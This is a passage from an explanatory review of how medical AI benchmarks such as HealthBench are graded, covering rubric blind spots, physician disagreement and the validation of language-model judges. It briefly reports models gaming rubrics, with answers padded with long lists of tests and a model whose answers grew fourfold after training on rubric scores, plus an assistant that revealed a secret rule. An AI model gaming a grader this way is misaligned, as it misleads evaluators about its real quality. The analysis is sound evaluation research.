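| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the error most often left the score unchanged. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because it has only about two criteria per task. Even the 31.1% for HealthBench likely overstates how well the rubrics detect errors. When an altered answer scored higher, the judge had often just graded a criterion inconsistently, and the same inconsistency must have lowered the scores of some altered answers too.

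Most of the errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They disagreed most about invented evidence. In one answer, the model had attached a made-up study to a correct statistic. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

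Every review of a wrong dose or a wrong threshold, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, found that the error could change treatment. Yet a wrong dose lowered the HealthBench score in only 19.9% of cases, and a wrong threshold in 15.8%. Rubrics were much better at catching answers that told patients to wait when they needed care. That error lowered the score in 72.8% of cases. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that some answers will miss an emergency, but can't foresee every number a model might get wrong.

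A better judge helps only a little. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 grade another 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers, each made up of an original and a version altered to contain an error. GPT-4.1 scored the original higher in 30.8% of pairs, Gemini in 39.8% and GLM in 40.9%. But GLM also scored the altered answer higher in 17.2% of pairs, about twice as often as the others.

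All three judges gave the same result (original answer higher, altered answer higher or a tie) for only 37.7% of the pairs. Kappa for any two judges was between 0.20 and 0.32. The judges seldom disagreed about which answer was better. In most disagreements, one judge had a tie and another didn't, since a different verdict on a single criterion is usually enough to break a tie.

The wording of the criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. A separate experiment used 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions and measured how often each judge scored the correct answer higher, counting a tie as half. With 12 general criteria, such as one requiring the answer to be medically accurate, GPT-4.1 reached 79% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B reached 58%. With about 29 criteria per question, most of which named specific facts, they reached 83% and 79%, respectively. Specific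 criteria give even a weak judge something to look for, so it relies less on its own medical knowledge.

Rubric writers can address predictable errors by adding criteria. Farrow and colleagues added criteria for their own 13 error types, and the judge then detected 90.6% of the invented evidence. But it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

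They also tried a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers for mistakes, so some of the flags may have been correct. An error that a rubric misses also goes unpenalized when developers use the rubric to train a model.

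### Credit for listing everything

One of the 13 error types was an extra diagnosis that the facts did not support. On LiveMedBench, adding such a diagnosis to an answer lowered the score in 6.5% of cases and raised it in 7.1%. If unnecessary additions rarely lower the score, the best strategy is to mention everything the rubric might include.

In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that a language model scored 89% on a set of cases about managing patients, where physicians had scored 34%. The main objection to this widely quoted result comes from the Substack writer allenlimd, who argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the rubric rewarded long lists. *Science* has also published the critique as an eLetter, a comment attached to the paper.

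One question in the test is about how to investigate unexplained weight loss. Its rubric has 19 points across 22 items and no penalty for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis is worth one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A physician who names the three or four most useful tests would score far below a model that lists 20 tests. A question about antibiotics is an exception because some wrong choices earn zero, but even these don't lose points.

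The critique gives another example from the paper, this one scored on a different scale. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, OpenAI's o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan scored one out of two, or "helpful". That biopsy is painful and has risks, but the scale had no way to subtract points for it.

The physicians' 34% also came from an earlier study with different graders, so the model and the physicians were not compared under the same conditions. This was true of five of the paper's six experiments.

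These points make the 55-point gap hard to interpret, but they don't show how much of it came from listing. To find out, someone would have to regrade the answers with penalties for unnecessary tests, which allenlimd did not do.

The paper's sixth experiment suggests that long lists of diagnoses don't fully explain o1's results. It compared o1 with two physicians on 76 emergency patients. With only the information available on arrival, o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By the time of admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to under three points and was no longer statistically significant. Only the first diagnosis counted, so a long list could not have produced o1's early lead, although the critique cites these results as further support for its argument. Brodeur and colleagues were more cautious than the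 headline figure implies, and noted that the model's gains were not robust in some of the other experiments.

HealthBench has two partial defences against long lists. Its negative criteria can penalise an answer for suggesting a needless biopsy, but only if a physician thought to write a criterion for it. The length penalty in HealthBench Professional applies to every long answer, whether the extra text is useful or not.

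### What an average score hides

Even with good rubrics, a benchmark may have too few of the cases a user cares about. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, found that 332 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations were about mental health. In a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, the mental health scores differed from the overall scores by −0.034 to +0.047, depending on the system.

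These differences are small and could be due to chance. If mental health had its usual share of the sample, it accounted for only about 33 conversations. The standard error for 33 conversations would be about 0.05, based on the figure Inspect Evals reports for 250.

The mix of topics is a bigger problem. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of the mental-health conversations (about 89), while suicidal crisis accounts for 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders for 1.5% (about five) and psychosis for 0.9% (about three). A model that went from full marks to zero on all three psychosis conversations would lose only 0.0006 from its overall score. The analysis recommends reporting results separately for each clinical area, but doing so for psychosis would first require many more conversations.

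## How far experts agree with one another

Better rubrics would remove some of these faults, but two physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a sound criterion. Testing a language-model judge then requires combining their verdicts into one label to compare with the judge's verdict.

### From several verdicts to one label

Suppose three physicians check whether an answer to the ear-wax question "advises water at body temperature". The answer says to use warm water. Two say it meets the criterion, and one says it doesn't.

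The cheapest method is to ask only one physician. In this example, there is a one-in-three chance of picking the dissenter, and the label would not show that the other two disagreed. It would also include any mistake the physician made.

If two of three physicians judge that an answer meets a criterion, a majority vote labels the criterion "met". Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, combined three physicians' verdicts this way for 1,296 answer-criterion pairs. Voting protects against one physician's mistake, but a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote, and the outvoted physician may be the one who knows the most about the topic.

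When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so some researchers drop the case. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares judges with HealthBench's physicians and calculates overall agreement only where the physicians agreed. This makes the test easier by removing the hardest cases. HealthBench's physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their labels. If two physicians had graded every case, dropping their disagreements would raise that figure to about 85%.

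Adjudication means keeping the disputed cases and having someone else settle them. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade each answer independently. The research team then resolved the disagreements, with its physician members taking the lead. The final labels depend heavily on those few people, who normally have no reason to revisit a verdict if both physicians made the same mistake.

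All these methods produce a single correct verdict, even for "warm water", where both verdicts are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the way researchers collect and combine ratings of such items can change which judge they select as best. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping all the verdicts, which would let a tester distinguish a judge that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of physicians. This requires more than two physicians per case, which HealthBench seldom has.

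### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 physician verdicts in OpenAI's released file. They counted each combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion as one case, which gave 29,511 cases graded by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was one against one, and the data can't show which verdict most physicians would have given.

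For comparison, two physicians who ignored the answers and said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases. The real physicians disagreed less often, but not by a huge margin.

The researchers found that differences in how readily physicians said "met" accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts (their spread around the average). Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh or careless graders don't explain the disagreement.

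The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variance as noise in physicians' judgment, but their model has no separate term for the case. The remainder therefore also includes variation that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The rate at which physicians disagree gives a rough estimate of how much. If two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60% of the total comes from physicians differing over the same case. A little under a quarter comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on, beyond those due to the criterion.

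The variance within a case has two possible causes. Physicians may consistently disagree, with one always accepting "warm water" as body temperature and another never accepting it, or the same physician may accept it one day and reject it another. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so nobody can separate the two causes.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, the pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Adding physicians to a panel averages out this inconsistency but doesn't settle a stable difference of opinion.

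The researchers found little that predicted when physicians would disagree. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 at predicting disagreement, where guessing would score 0.5. Physicians did agree more on clearly good answers than on borderline ones, but partly because the researchers measured an answer's quality from the same physicians' verdicts.

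### Agreement on other tests

The rate at which physicians disagreed in HealthBench is not unusual. In Hisada and colleagues' study, the two physicians gave the same verdict in only 75.6% of 911 comparisons, even though most of the criteria were each specific to one conversation.

The physicians in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed more. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with a reference formed from those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreements between those two. On average, a physician matched the reference 92.3% of the time. Agreement was higher partly because a reference built from several people contains fewer errors than one colleague's verdicts.

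Agreement also varied with the type of criterion. All the answers interpreted laboratory reports. The physicians' average macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.962 on criteria about whether the answer had calculated a value correctly, but 0.801 on criteria about applying medical evidence to the patient. HealthBench's file covers only 34 general criteria, and none involves checking a calculation. That may be why the choice of criterion explained so little of the disagreement there.

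Physicians disagree more when they also have to decide how good an answer is. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had 15 clinicians rate 250 items, mostly AI-generated, on ten qualities such as accuracy and empathy. The scale had four points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Depending on the task, two clinicians gave the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. Agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6% when the researchers merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", so much of the disagreement was about degree.

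The clinicians also had to imagine an expert's answer before rating each item, and eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could. Two clinicians who imagine different answers will rate the same text differently.

### Missing information and medical ambiguity

A physician might hesitate over the ear-wax question because nobody knows how well peroxide works, or because the user didn't say whether they have had ear surgery. Asking the user would resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. In a separate exercise, physicians labeled HealthBench cases for both kinds. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases.

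| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information raised the share of cases with disagreement from 13.2% to 28.0%. This multiplied the odds of disagreement (the share of cases with it divided by the share without it) by 2.55, from 0.15 to 0.39. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), though a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

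Physicians can agree on whether an answer meets these criteria and still disagree about medicine's open questions, because the criteria are all general. Two physicians with opposite views on peroxide, for example, can agree that an answer stated that the evidence was weak. But when the person asking has left out their medical history, the physicians have to decide whether the model should have asked about it, and they may make different assumptions about the patient.

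The comparison may also mix the effect of missing information with the effect of different criteria, since conversations with missing information may have had different criteria from the others. The researchers don't report adjusting for this. Physicians disagreed most often on the group of criteria about seeking context, in 30.0% of cases.

The labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Adding the missing details to every conversation would probably reduce disagreement somewhat, but most of it would remain. The added details would also make the test less realistic, since patients often leave out important information.

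### How often a perfect judge would match a physician

Disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can appear to perform. To estimate the limit, suppose that every case has one correct verdict and that each physician gets it wrong with the same probability, *e*, independently of the other. Two physicians then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × *e* × (1 − *e*) = 0.225, so *e* ≈ 0.13

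On these assumptions, each physician is wrong in about 13% of cases. A judge that was always right would match one physician only about 87% of the time and would be marked wrong in the other 13% of cases.

The two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, so a judge can agree with one physician more often than the other physician does and still make many mistakes. For example, a judge that agreed with one physician 80% of the time would be wrong in about 10% of cases, if the judge's errors and the physicians' errors were all independent.

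A larger panel raises the limit. The majority of three such physicians would be wrong in about 4.6% of cases, so a perfect judge would match the majority verdict about 95% of the time.

The calculation depends on how errors are spread across cases. Suppose instead that physicians are always right in 55% of cases and effectively toss a coin in the other 45%. They would still disagree on 22.5% of cases, but a perfect judge would match one physician in all of the easy cases and half of the hard ones, or 77.5% overall. The same disagreement rate is therefore compatible with a limit of 87% or 77.5%. The true limit is probably somewhere between, because the disagreement rate varies a lot between types of conversation but no group of cases looks purely random.

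Physicians' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Two physicians who learned the same outdated dose will both approve an answer that gives it, and this will count as agreement. Their true error rate is then higher than their rate of disagreement suggests, so a perfect judge would match them less often than that rate implies. A judge that had learned the same outdated dose would match them more often than a perfect judge would.

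The assumption of equal error rates matters less. If one physician were never wrong and the other were wrong in 22.5% of cases, a perfect judge would agree with them 89% of the time on average.

For "warm water", however, it is hard to say that either physician made an error. The calculation does not account for cases with two acceptable verdicts or for lasting disagreements over values.

Hisada and colleagues' adjudicated labels don't provide an independent check on the 87% figure. Their two physicians disagreed in 24.4% of comparisons, and each time the adjudicators had to side with one of them. If the adjudicators left the agreed verdicts alone, a physician matched the final labels 87.8% of the time on average. That average would be the same whichever physician the adjudicators sided with each time, so it doesn't show that physicians are wrong in about 12% of cases.

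### When the whole panel is wrong

Physicians can agree on something false. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) lists 395 medical reversals, which are once-standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. Before the trial, a panel of physicians might well have approved an answer recommending one of these practices, with high agreement. A judge that correctly rejected the answer would then have looked unreliable.

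A test that treats human opinion as the correct answer can't easily recognise a model that knows better than the experts. *Position* therefore argues that researchers should make much more use of what happened to real patients after treatment. It compares the present situation to medicine before the 1990s, when the movement for evidence-based medicine objected that too many decisions rested on the opinions of individual experts.

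### Clinical guidelines and expert opinion

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to HealthBench in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, arguing that criteria based on expert opinion may build in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They want the criteria to be grounded in clinical practice guidelines, in which medical bodies review the evidence and recommend treatments.

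Their proposal would link each criterion to a particular version of a guideline, so that the criterion could be updated when the guideline changed. Criteria with stronger evidence would count for more, using GRADE, a widely used system for rating how certain evidence is. The scoring would also allow exceptions where the context calls for them. The proposal is for training models as well as testing them, and the paper's abstract reports no trial of it.

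*GAPS* (2025) also criticizes HealthBench because its physicians gave each criterion a weight without explaining why one mattered more than another. The GAPS team instead built a system that generates rubrics automatically from guidelines.

Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents, so a reader who doubts one of these criteria can look up its source. A language model checked the links, and physicians reviewed its findings. The physicians had to confirm that each passage applied to the patient in question, including the patient's age, the laboratory test and the units.

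This still required expert judgment. Physicians wrote the criteria and set the weights, and independent experts decided what to do when guidelines conflicted. The physicians who graded the answers agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, even though they could all read the document the evidence came from.

Grounding the criteria in guidelines also meant that some required the answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the question hadn't asked for one. The models earned an average of 16.5% of the points for this group of criteria, compared with 36.6% for applying the evidence. An answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points for attribution. An answer that relied on equivalent international guidance might also have received no credit.

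The two sides may be closer in practice than their dispute suggests. *Position* compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 881 of them. Of the rest, 150 were not clinical, 67 had no counterpart in the guidelines, 28 were the contradictions already mentioned, and nine concerned acknowledged gaps in the evidence. The guidelines therefore supported about 89% of the clinical criteria that physicians had written.

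Linking criteria to guidelines would help find the 28 contradictions, which could matter a great deal to a patient. But it would not help with the 76 clinical criteria that the guidelines did not address or for which evidence was missing. Deleting those criteria would remove from the test the points on which a clinician may most want help. An experienced physician's opinion may be the best standard available for them.

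Expert opinion is more useful when experts explain what it is based on. KevinMD's *Clinical practice guidelines have problems but they're not broken* (2019), a physician's blog post, repeats a distinction from the *BMJ* between expert evidence and expert opinion. A patient gives evidence when he says that a screening test found his cancer and that he is alive ten years later, but he gives an opinion when he says that the test saved his life. A physician who writes a rubric criterion without a guideline could record the cases or studies behind it so that a reviewer could check them.

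Guidelines can also be wrong for the place where a patient lives. Maaløe, Ørtved and colleagues (2021), in *The injustice of unfit clinical practice guidelines in low-resource realities*, argue that poorer countries urgently need guidelines adapted to their circumstances. A criterion that requires a scan may have excellent evidence behind it but be useless to a nurse whose clinic has no scanner. Mutisya and colleagues, who focus particularly on African health systems, allow for exceptions in such cases in their proposal. Someone who knows the clinic would still have to decide when an exception applies.

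## Testing a judge against the experts

A language model usually judges which answers meet each criterion in a rubric. Researchers test that model with a meta-evaluation, which compares its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers. Some published judges do worse than the experts and others appear to do better, but part of this difference comes from how the researchers compared them.

### A meta-evaluation step by step

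Hisada and colleagues tested nine judges before choosing one to grade their Japanese version of HealthBench. The nine judges came from five language models, three of which were tested at more than one reasoning setting.

The researchers took one answer to each of 77 conversations from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. The choice of answers matters because a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers can be unreliable on other kinds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose answers became four times as long after training on rubric scores. Judges disagreed about whether the model's answers met about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before the training, and nearly half afterwards.

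Two physicians judged each answer. After adjudication, their verdicts gave 997 labels, of which 48.2% were "met". The physicians reviewed the wording of the criteria in the same session, so they may have understood them better than an outside panel would.

Next, the judges graded the same items without seeing the physicians' verdicts. The researchers had fixed their rule for choosing a judge before they saw any results. A team that tries dozens of judges and prompts and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck, so its judge will probably do worse on new cases.

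Finally, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the labels and how well the two physicians agreed with each other. Without the second measurement, a judge's low score could mean either that the judge is poor or that the criteria are hard to apply.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It is easy to understand, but a judge can score higher simply by favouring the more common verdict. On HealthBench, a judge that always answers "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

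Suppose an expert gives 100 verdicts, 77 of them "met". The table compares that judge with a hypothetical one that reads the answers and is good at spotting failures but sometimes too strict.

| | Always answers "met" | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert's "met" verdicts | 77 of 77 | 57 of 77 |
| Matches the expert's "not met" verdicts | 0 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 76% |
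| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

By raw agreement, the useless judge wins. Macro F1 corrects this by scoring each verdict separately:

F1 for "met" = 2 × (items both graders call "met") ÷ (judge's "met" verdicts + expert's "met" verdicts)

For the judge that always answers "met", the F1 for "met" is 2 × 77 ÷ (100 + 77), or 0.87. Its F1 for "not met" is zero because it never gives that verdict. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.44.

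Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict. The judge that reads the answers gives the verdict "met" 61 times, so chance agreement is 0.61 × 0.77 + 0.39 × 0.23, or 55.9%. Its kappa is therefore 0.46. For the other judge, chance agreement is 77%, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is zero.

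Kappa can be hard to interpret when one verdict is very rare. When Hisada and colleagues asked two physicians whether each criterion needed fixing, the physicians agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was close to zero. The agreement came almost entirely from criteria that neither physician flagged. At least one physician flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria, but they almost never flagged the same one. The researchers took the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, not that the reviewers were reliable.

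A fourth measure, case-score error, takes account of each criterion's points, which the other three ignore. It is the average absolute difference between an answer's score based on the judge's verdicts and its score based on the experts' verdicts. In the earlier ear-wax example, one wrong verdict out of four produced an error of 0.40.

### The HealthBench grader

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. They also report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

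Those percentages are probably macro F1 scores, because they are too low for raw agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that two physicians gave the same verdict in roughly 70% to 81% of cases, depending on the group of criteria. Whichever measure the percentages represent, the grader seems to match physicians about as well as they match one another, but its score of 0.709 does not mean that 71% of its verdicts are correct.

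Hisada and colleagues found a less favourable result on a small part of the same data. They ran judges in English on 52 HealthBench conversations for which OpenAI had released physicians' verdicts. The judges' macro F1 was between 0.667 and 0.674, lower than the 0.728 physicians scored against one another. The figures are fairly comparable because both use individual physicians' verdicts as the reference. But 852 physician verdicts are too few to establish how the judges compare with physicians on HealthBench as a whole.

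The macro F1 scores of 0.709 and 0.674 don't show that GPT-4.1 was the better judge, because they come from different samples and researchers calculate macro F1 in different ways. They may calculate it for each criterion and average the results, or pool all the verdicts first. They may also compare the judge with each physician in turn or with the majority of physicians.

The same verdicts can make a judge look mediocre or excellent, depending on how the researcher averages the scores. In an invented example, a judge grades 100 answers on each of two criteria. On the first, experts marked 50 answers "met" and 50 "not met", and the judge agrees with them on 45 of each. On the second, experts marked 98 answers "met", and the judge answers "met" every time. The judge's macro F1 is 0.90 on the first criterion and just under 0.50 on the second, for an average of 0.70. If the researcher instead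 pools all 200 verdicts before calculating macro F1, the result is 0.92.

### Whether judges beat physicians

All nine judges in the Japanese study had higher agreement scores than the two physicians had with each other. The table shows each of the five models at its best setting. The last column shows how far, on average, the judge's case scores were above or below those from the adjudicated labels.

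| Grader | Macro F1 | Case-score error | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.851 | 0.144 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.197 | −0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.824 | 0.226 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 | −0.219 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.235 | |

The judges and the physicians were compared with different references, so these scores don't show that language models now grade better than physicians. The 0.851 compares a judge with labels produced by two physicians and a further review. The 0.756 compares one physician with another, and each physician's slips and unusual readings lower the result. Hisada and colleagues point out that adjudication removed many of these differences from the labels used to test the judge.

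The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels, both higher than the best judge. This comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because the labels came from their own verdicts.

A fairer test would compare the judge with each physician separately. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The best judge matched about 85% of the adjudicated labels, and a physician matched 87.8% on average. The judge and a physician agree when both match the label or both differ from it. If their errors are independent, they would agree in about 76% of cases (0.85 × 0.878 + 0.15 × 0.122), close to the 75.6% of cases in which the two physicians agreed with each other.

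On this estimate, the best judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. That is useful for a 27-billion-parameter model that the team could run on its own hardware, but it is not evidence that the model grades better than physicians. The estimate could be too low if the judge and the physicians tended to make the same mistakes on hard cases.

The table also shows why one measure is not enough. GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher macro F1 than the physicians did with each other, but also a larger case-score error. Most of its mistakes were in the same direction, making its scores too low by 0.219 on average. Such mistakes add up within a case, whereas random ones would partly cancel. A judge that is equally strict with every model can still rank them correctly, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model had reached a required score.

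The sample doesn't show a clear difference in macro F1 between Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.826 to 0.874) and either Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the order of these leading judges means little. A team choosing among the three could reasonably decide on cost or case-score error.

Another widely cited comparison comes from MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues' collection of medical tests for language models. It used a jury, which combines the ratings of several language models into one. Borgohain and Mariathas report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. This measure is 1 when raters give the same scores, and near 0 when two ratings of the same answer are no more alike than ratings of different answers.

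The gap of 0.04 is small, and both figures are low. The jury also benefits from combining several ratings, which averages out some of their random errors, whereas each clinician rates alone. This advantage is unrelated to medical judgment, and a jury of clinicians would probably also have agreed better with other clinicians than one clinician did.

### Testing a judge as a replacement for one expert

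Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a more even comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The tester leaves one expert out of the panel, then measures how well that expert's verdicts and the judge's verdicts each match those of the remaining experts. Neither the judge nor the expert left out has contributed to the verdicts they are measured against.

The tester repeats this for every expert and uses a statistical test to decide each comparison. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person. If the judge does well enough against at least half of the experts, the result supports using it in their place.

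The test works best when at least three experts grade the same items. HealthBench and the Japanese study mostly have two expert verdicts per item. Zhao and colleagues' study of laboratory reports would suit the test better because three physicians graded every item. Passing the test shows only that a judge agrees with experts as well as another expert does, and the judge may still share their mistakes.

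The test also depends on experts choosing one verdict per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, by Guerdan and colleagues, deals with criteria for which more than one verdict is reasonable. The researchers let experts mark every verdict they consider acceptable.

The earlier "warm water" answer got a two-to-one vote for "met", so a judge that answers "not met" would count as wrong. But if all three physicians consider either verdict acceptable, the judge has made no mistake. If the answer instead says "37 degrees" and the physicians consider only "met" acceptable, a judge that answers "not met" has clearly made a mistake.

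A test that forces a choice treats a disagreement over a borderline case as the same error as a clear mistake. A judge that happens to settle borderline cases as the physicians do can therefore score higher than one that makes fewer clear mistakes. Collecting all the acceptable verdicts avoids this, though it takes more of the experts' time. The ambiguity remains in the benchmark itself, where the program still needs one verdict to calculate a score and must either give the answer about warm water its points or withhold them.

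### Judges in other fields

Researchers have run similar tests on very different kinds of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges of the output of AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, covers research reports and records of coding sessions. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with three legal experts on answers to 50 Chinese legal questions.

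*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) graded attempts to replicate machine-learning research, using rubrics co-written with the original papers' authors. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers work from 44 occupations, a grading model compared pieces of work such as slide decks and spreadsheets.

| Work | Task for the judge | Measure | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
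| Research reports (Peng and colleagues) | Check one criterion | Balanced accuracy | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding sessions (Peng and colleagues) | Check one criterion | Balanced accuracy | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Replications of papers (Starace and colleagues) | Check one criterion | F1, averaged over papers | 0.83 | |
| Legal answers (Chen and colleagues) | Check one criterion | Raw agreement | 79.4% | |
| Office work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Choose the better piece of work | Raw agreement | 66% | 71% |

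Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "met" items the judge gets right and the share of "not met" items it gets right. Since the measures differ, the table does not show that legal answers are harder to grade than research reports.

The same raw agreement can give different kappas, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. The legal judge's 79.4% agreement gave a kappa of 0.589, which implies that about 50% agreement was expected by chance. If the judge and the experts had each answered "met" 77% of the time, as HealthBench's physicians did, the same 79.4% would have given a kappa of only about 0.42.

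The high scores on research reports are partly due to how Peng and colleagues prepared the test. They removed about 6% of the criteria because people could not verify them or would interpret them differently, such as one that asks for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. They also tried out several professional labelling teams, chose the most accurate, and gave it further training. Two groups of people then agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.808, compared with 0.51 for the Japanese physicians.

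The best judge for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did as well as the people, a stronger result than the one from Japan. The people had the advantage, because the reference again came from their own verdicts after adjudication. But the result applies to clear criteria, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out some of the ambiguity a judge would meet in practice.

Coding sessions were harder to grade, probably because the evidence is spread over a much longer text. The average session ran to about 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7,100 for a research report. To check a criterion about the use of tools, the judge may have to inspect every command, including failed attempts and later repairs, and it can easily find one piece of evidence but miss another. In one example, an assistant had a hidden instruction not to reveal passwords or mention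 the rule. It refused a user's request for a secret key but explained the rule. The judge gave credit for the refusal and missed that the assistant had revealed the rule.

Judges with similar scores can also fail on different items. The errors of any two of the three leading proprietary models overlapped by only about 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. GPT-5.4 tended to grade coding too strictly and research reports too leniently. Replacing a judge with an equally accurate one will therefore still change many individual verdicts, and developers should check the new judge on the kind of work it will grade.

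In the replication study, the judge also had to find evidence in a codebase that was often too long for the model to read at once, so it ranked the files by relevance and read only the top ten. A criterion about any other file could get the wrong verdict even if the model would have understood the code.

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as their judge largely because of its cost. It reached an F1 of 0.83 at about $66 per attempt, while the stronger o1 reached 0.84 for $830. Random verdicts scored 0.49. A human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. The researchers call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person but say it is less accurate than an expert. Their test covers only five papers and treats the human grades as correct, so the F1 scores don't measure how often a second expert would have disagreed with them.

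A judge that errs fairly often may still be acceptable for a benchmark that only ranks models. The legal judge disagreed with an expert on about one verdict in five, yet on average it ordered 90% of model pairs the same way the experts did. Errors that affect all models equally do little to change their order. However, this check used only six models, and it is weaker evidence of whether a particular legal answer received the right grade.

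Agreement was lowest for office work, where the grader had to decide which of two pieces of work was better without a list of criteria. The experts it was compared with considered style, format and relevance as well as accuracy. One expert might prefer a spreadsheet with correct figures and poor formatting, while another might consider it unfit to send to a client. Experts spent over an hour on average on each comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time.

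The grader's 66% is 5 points below the experts' 71%. If there were no ties, guessing would give about 50%, so the grader was about three quarters as far above chance as the experts (16 points compared with 21). Patwardhan and colleagues recommend using human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

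## Biases and random error in model judges

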